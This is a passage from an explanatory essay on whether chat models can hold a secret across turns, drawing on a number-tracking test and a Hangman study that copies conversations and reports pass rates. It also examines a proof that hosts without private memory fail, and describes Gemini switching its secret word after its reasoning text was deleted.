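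A number trick shows that a model can also pass such a test without having kept a secret. The models had to "think of" four numbers, follow instructions to copy, move and discard them, and then name two numbers, which always match if the steps are followed correctly. Most models that answered directly succeeded less than 6% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, succeeded in all 150 trials. But R1 could have chosen the numbers after reading the last instruction and then worked through the steps.

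### Hangman with copied conversations

By copying the conversation, a researcher can check whether the host would have named the same word under different questioning, which a player in a normal game can't do. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, had models host the game for a program that guessed letters. After four turns, they made several copies of the conversation. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its word, and in each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate. There were five candidates, including the revealed word, all meant to fit the letters so far. The model passed if it confirmed the revealed word and rejected the other four.

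They ran 50 games for each model and method. The table shows the percentage that the models passed.

| Method | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible conversation only | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| All private reasoning kept | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Private notes, rewritten every turn | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |

The results for the visible conversation are about as bad as guessing. A model that answered "yes" to each candidate independently with a probability of 0.2 would pass 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or 8%, of the time, and no other fixed probability does better. Some models rejected every candidate, and others confirmed several. Four commercial and academic memory systems didn't help, because they stored what the player and the model had said, which didn't include the secret word.

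In a medical version of the game, each model played a patient with a secret illness. Keeping the private reasoning helped three of the four models, but Qwen3 32B passed only 16% of games with it. That model often revealed the illness too early, which counted as a failure even though a model that reveals an illness has clearly settled on one.

### What the Hangman theorem proves

Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that models without private memory can't play properly. It concerns any agent whose replies depend only on the visible conversation. Such an agent, they claim, can't guarantee both that its replies always fit one fixed secret and that the conversation leaves more than one secret possible until the rules of the game settle it. Applied to Hangman, the proof goes as follows:

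1. Suppose that the conversation so far fits both "planet" and "python", and the player asks whether the word contains an A.
2. A host whose word is "planet" must say yes, and a host whose word is "python" must say no.
3. The conversation is identical in both cases, and the agent has nothing else to go on, so its probability of saying yes is also identical.
4. That probability can't be both 1 and 0, so the agent must fail for at least one of the two words.

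The third step assumes that the secret can differ while the conversation stays the same. This is true if the host picks a word at random and doesn't write it down, but not if the opening message determines the word.

An agent could use "planet" as its secret word whenever someone opens with "Let's play Hangman". It can work out the word again from that message at every turn, so its replies all fit "planet" even though it never has to write the word. A player who sees only the conversation can't rule out "python" until the guessed letters do. This agent meets both conditions as Baldelli and colleagues define them, because the conditions require only that the replies fit some fixed secret. The proof therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that no such agent can be a consistent host for every word the conversation allows, though it can be one for a single word.

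The agent could vary its word by basing it on the exact phrasing of the opening message. But it couldn't choose different words at random for two players who open with the same message, just as it couldn't hold two random primes internally while printing their product.

Baldelli and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that a model which always takes the most likely token would choose the same secret every time. Their models tended to do this even with some randomness, and GPT-OSS 120B strongly favored "planet". The generation loop doesn't prevent a transformer from selecting that word while processing the opening message and retrieving it from the KV cache at every later turn. The theorem alone therefore doesn't explain the low scores for the visible conversation, which also reflect what these models have learned to do.

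### Lost secrets and present answers

A chatbot's ability to keep a randomly chosen secret depends largely on what its software saves. A reasoning model can pick a word in its chain of thought, but Baldelli and colleagues report that standard chat interfaces delete this text between turns. In November 2025, the researchers played Hangman with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. All three played the game, but when challenged, they responded that they had no stored word. A provider could change this by saving the reasoning or giving the model a private notepad. Both methods worked in the experiment without any change to the network.

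The summary of Gemini's reasoning shows that it switched to a new word after its earlier reasoning text disappeared. In the first turn, Gemini chose "GALAXY" and displayed six blanks. When the player asked about the letter A, its new reasoning settled on "JUNGLE", and it replied that there was no A. This reply was correct for the word in its reasoning at the time. A model's failure to keep a secret between turns is therefore not evidence that it lacks an answer when it replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 likewise represented "Soccer" just before naming a sport, whether or not it had chosen soccer earlier.

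A traveller could turn the subway question into a secret-keeping game by first asking only whether there is a direct train. If the model says "Yes" and then names the E when asked which one, it may not have chosen the E before the second question. If a copy of the same conversation named the F, that would show that the model hadn't committed to one train when it said "Yes", although its hidden states could already have represented both. The original question doesn't require a secret, because the reply names the train.
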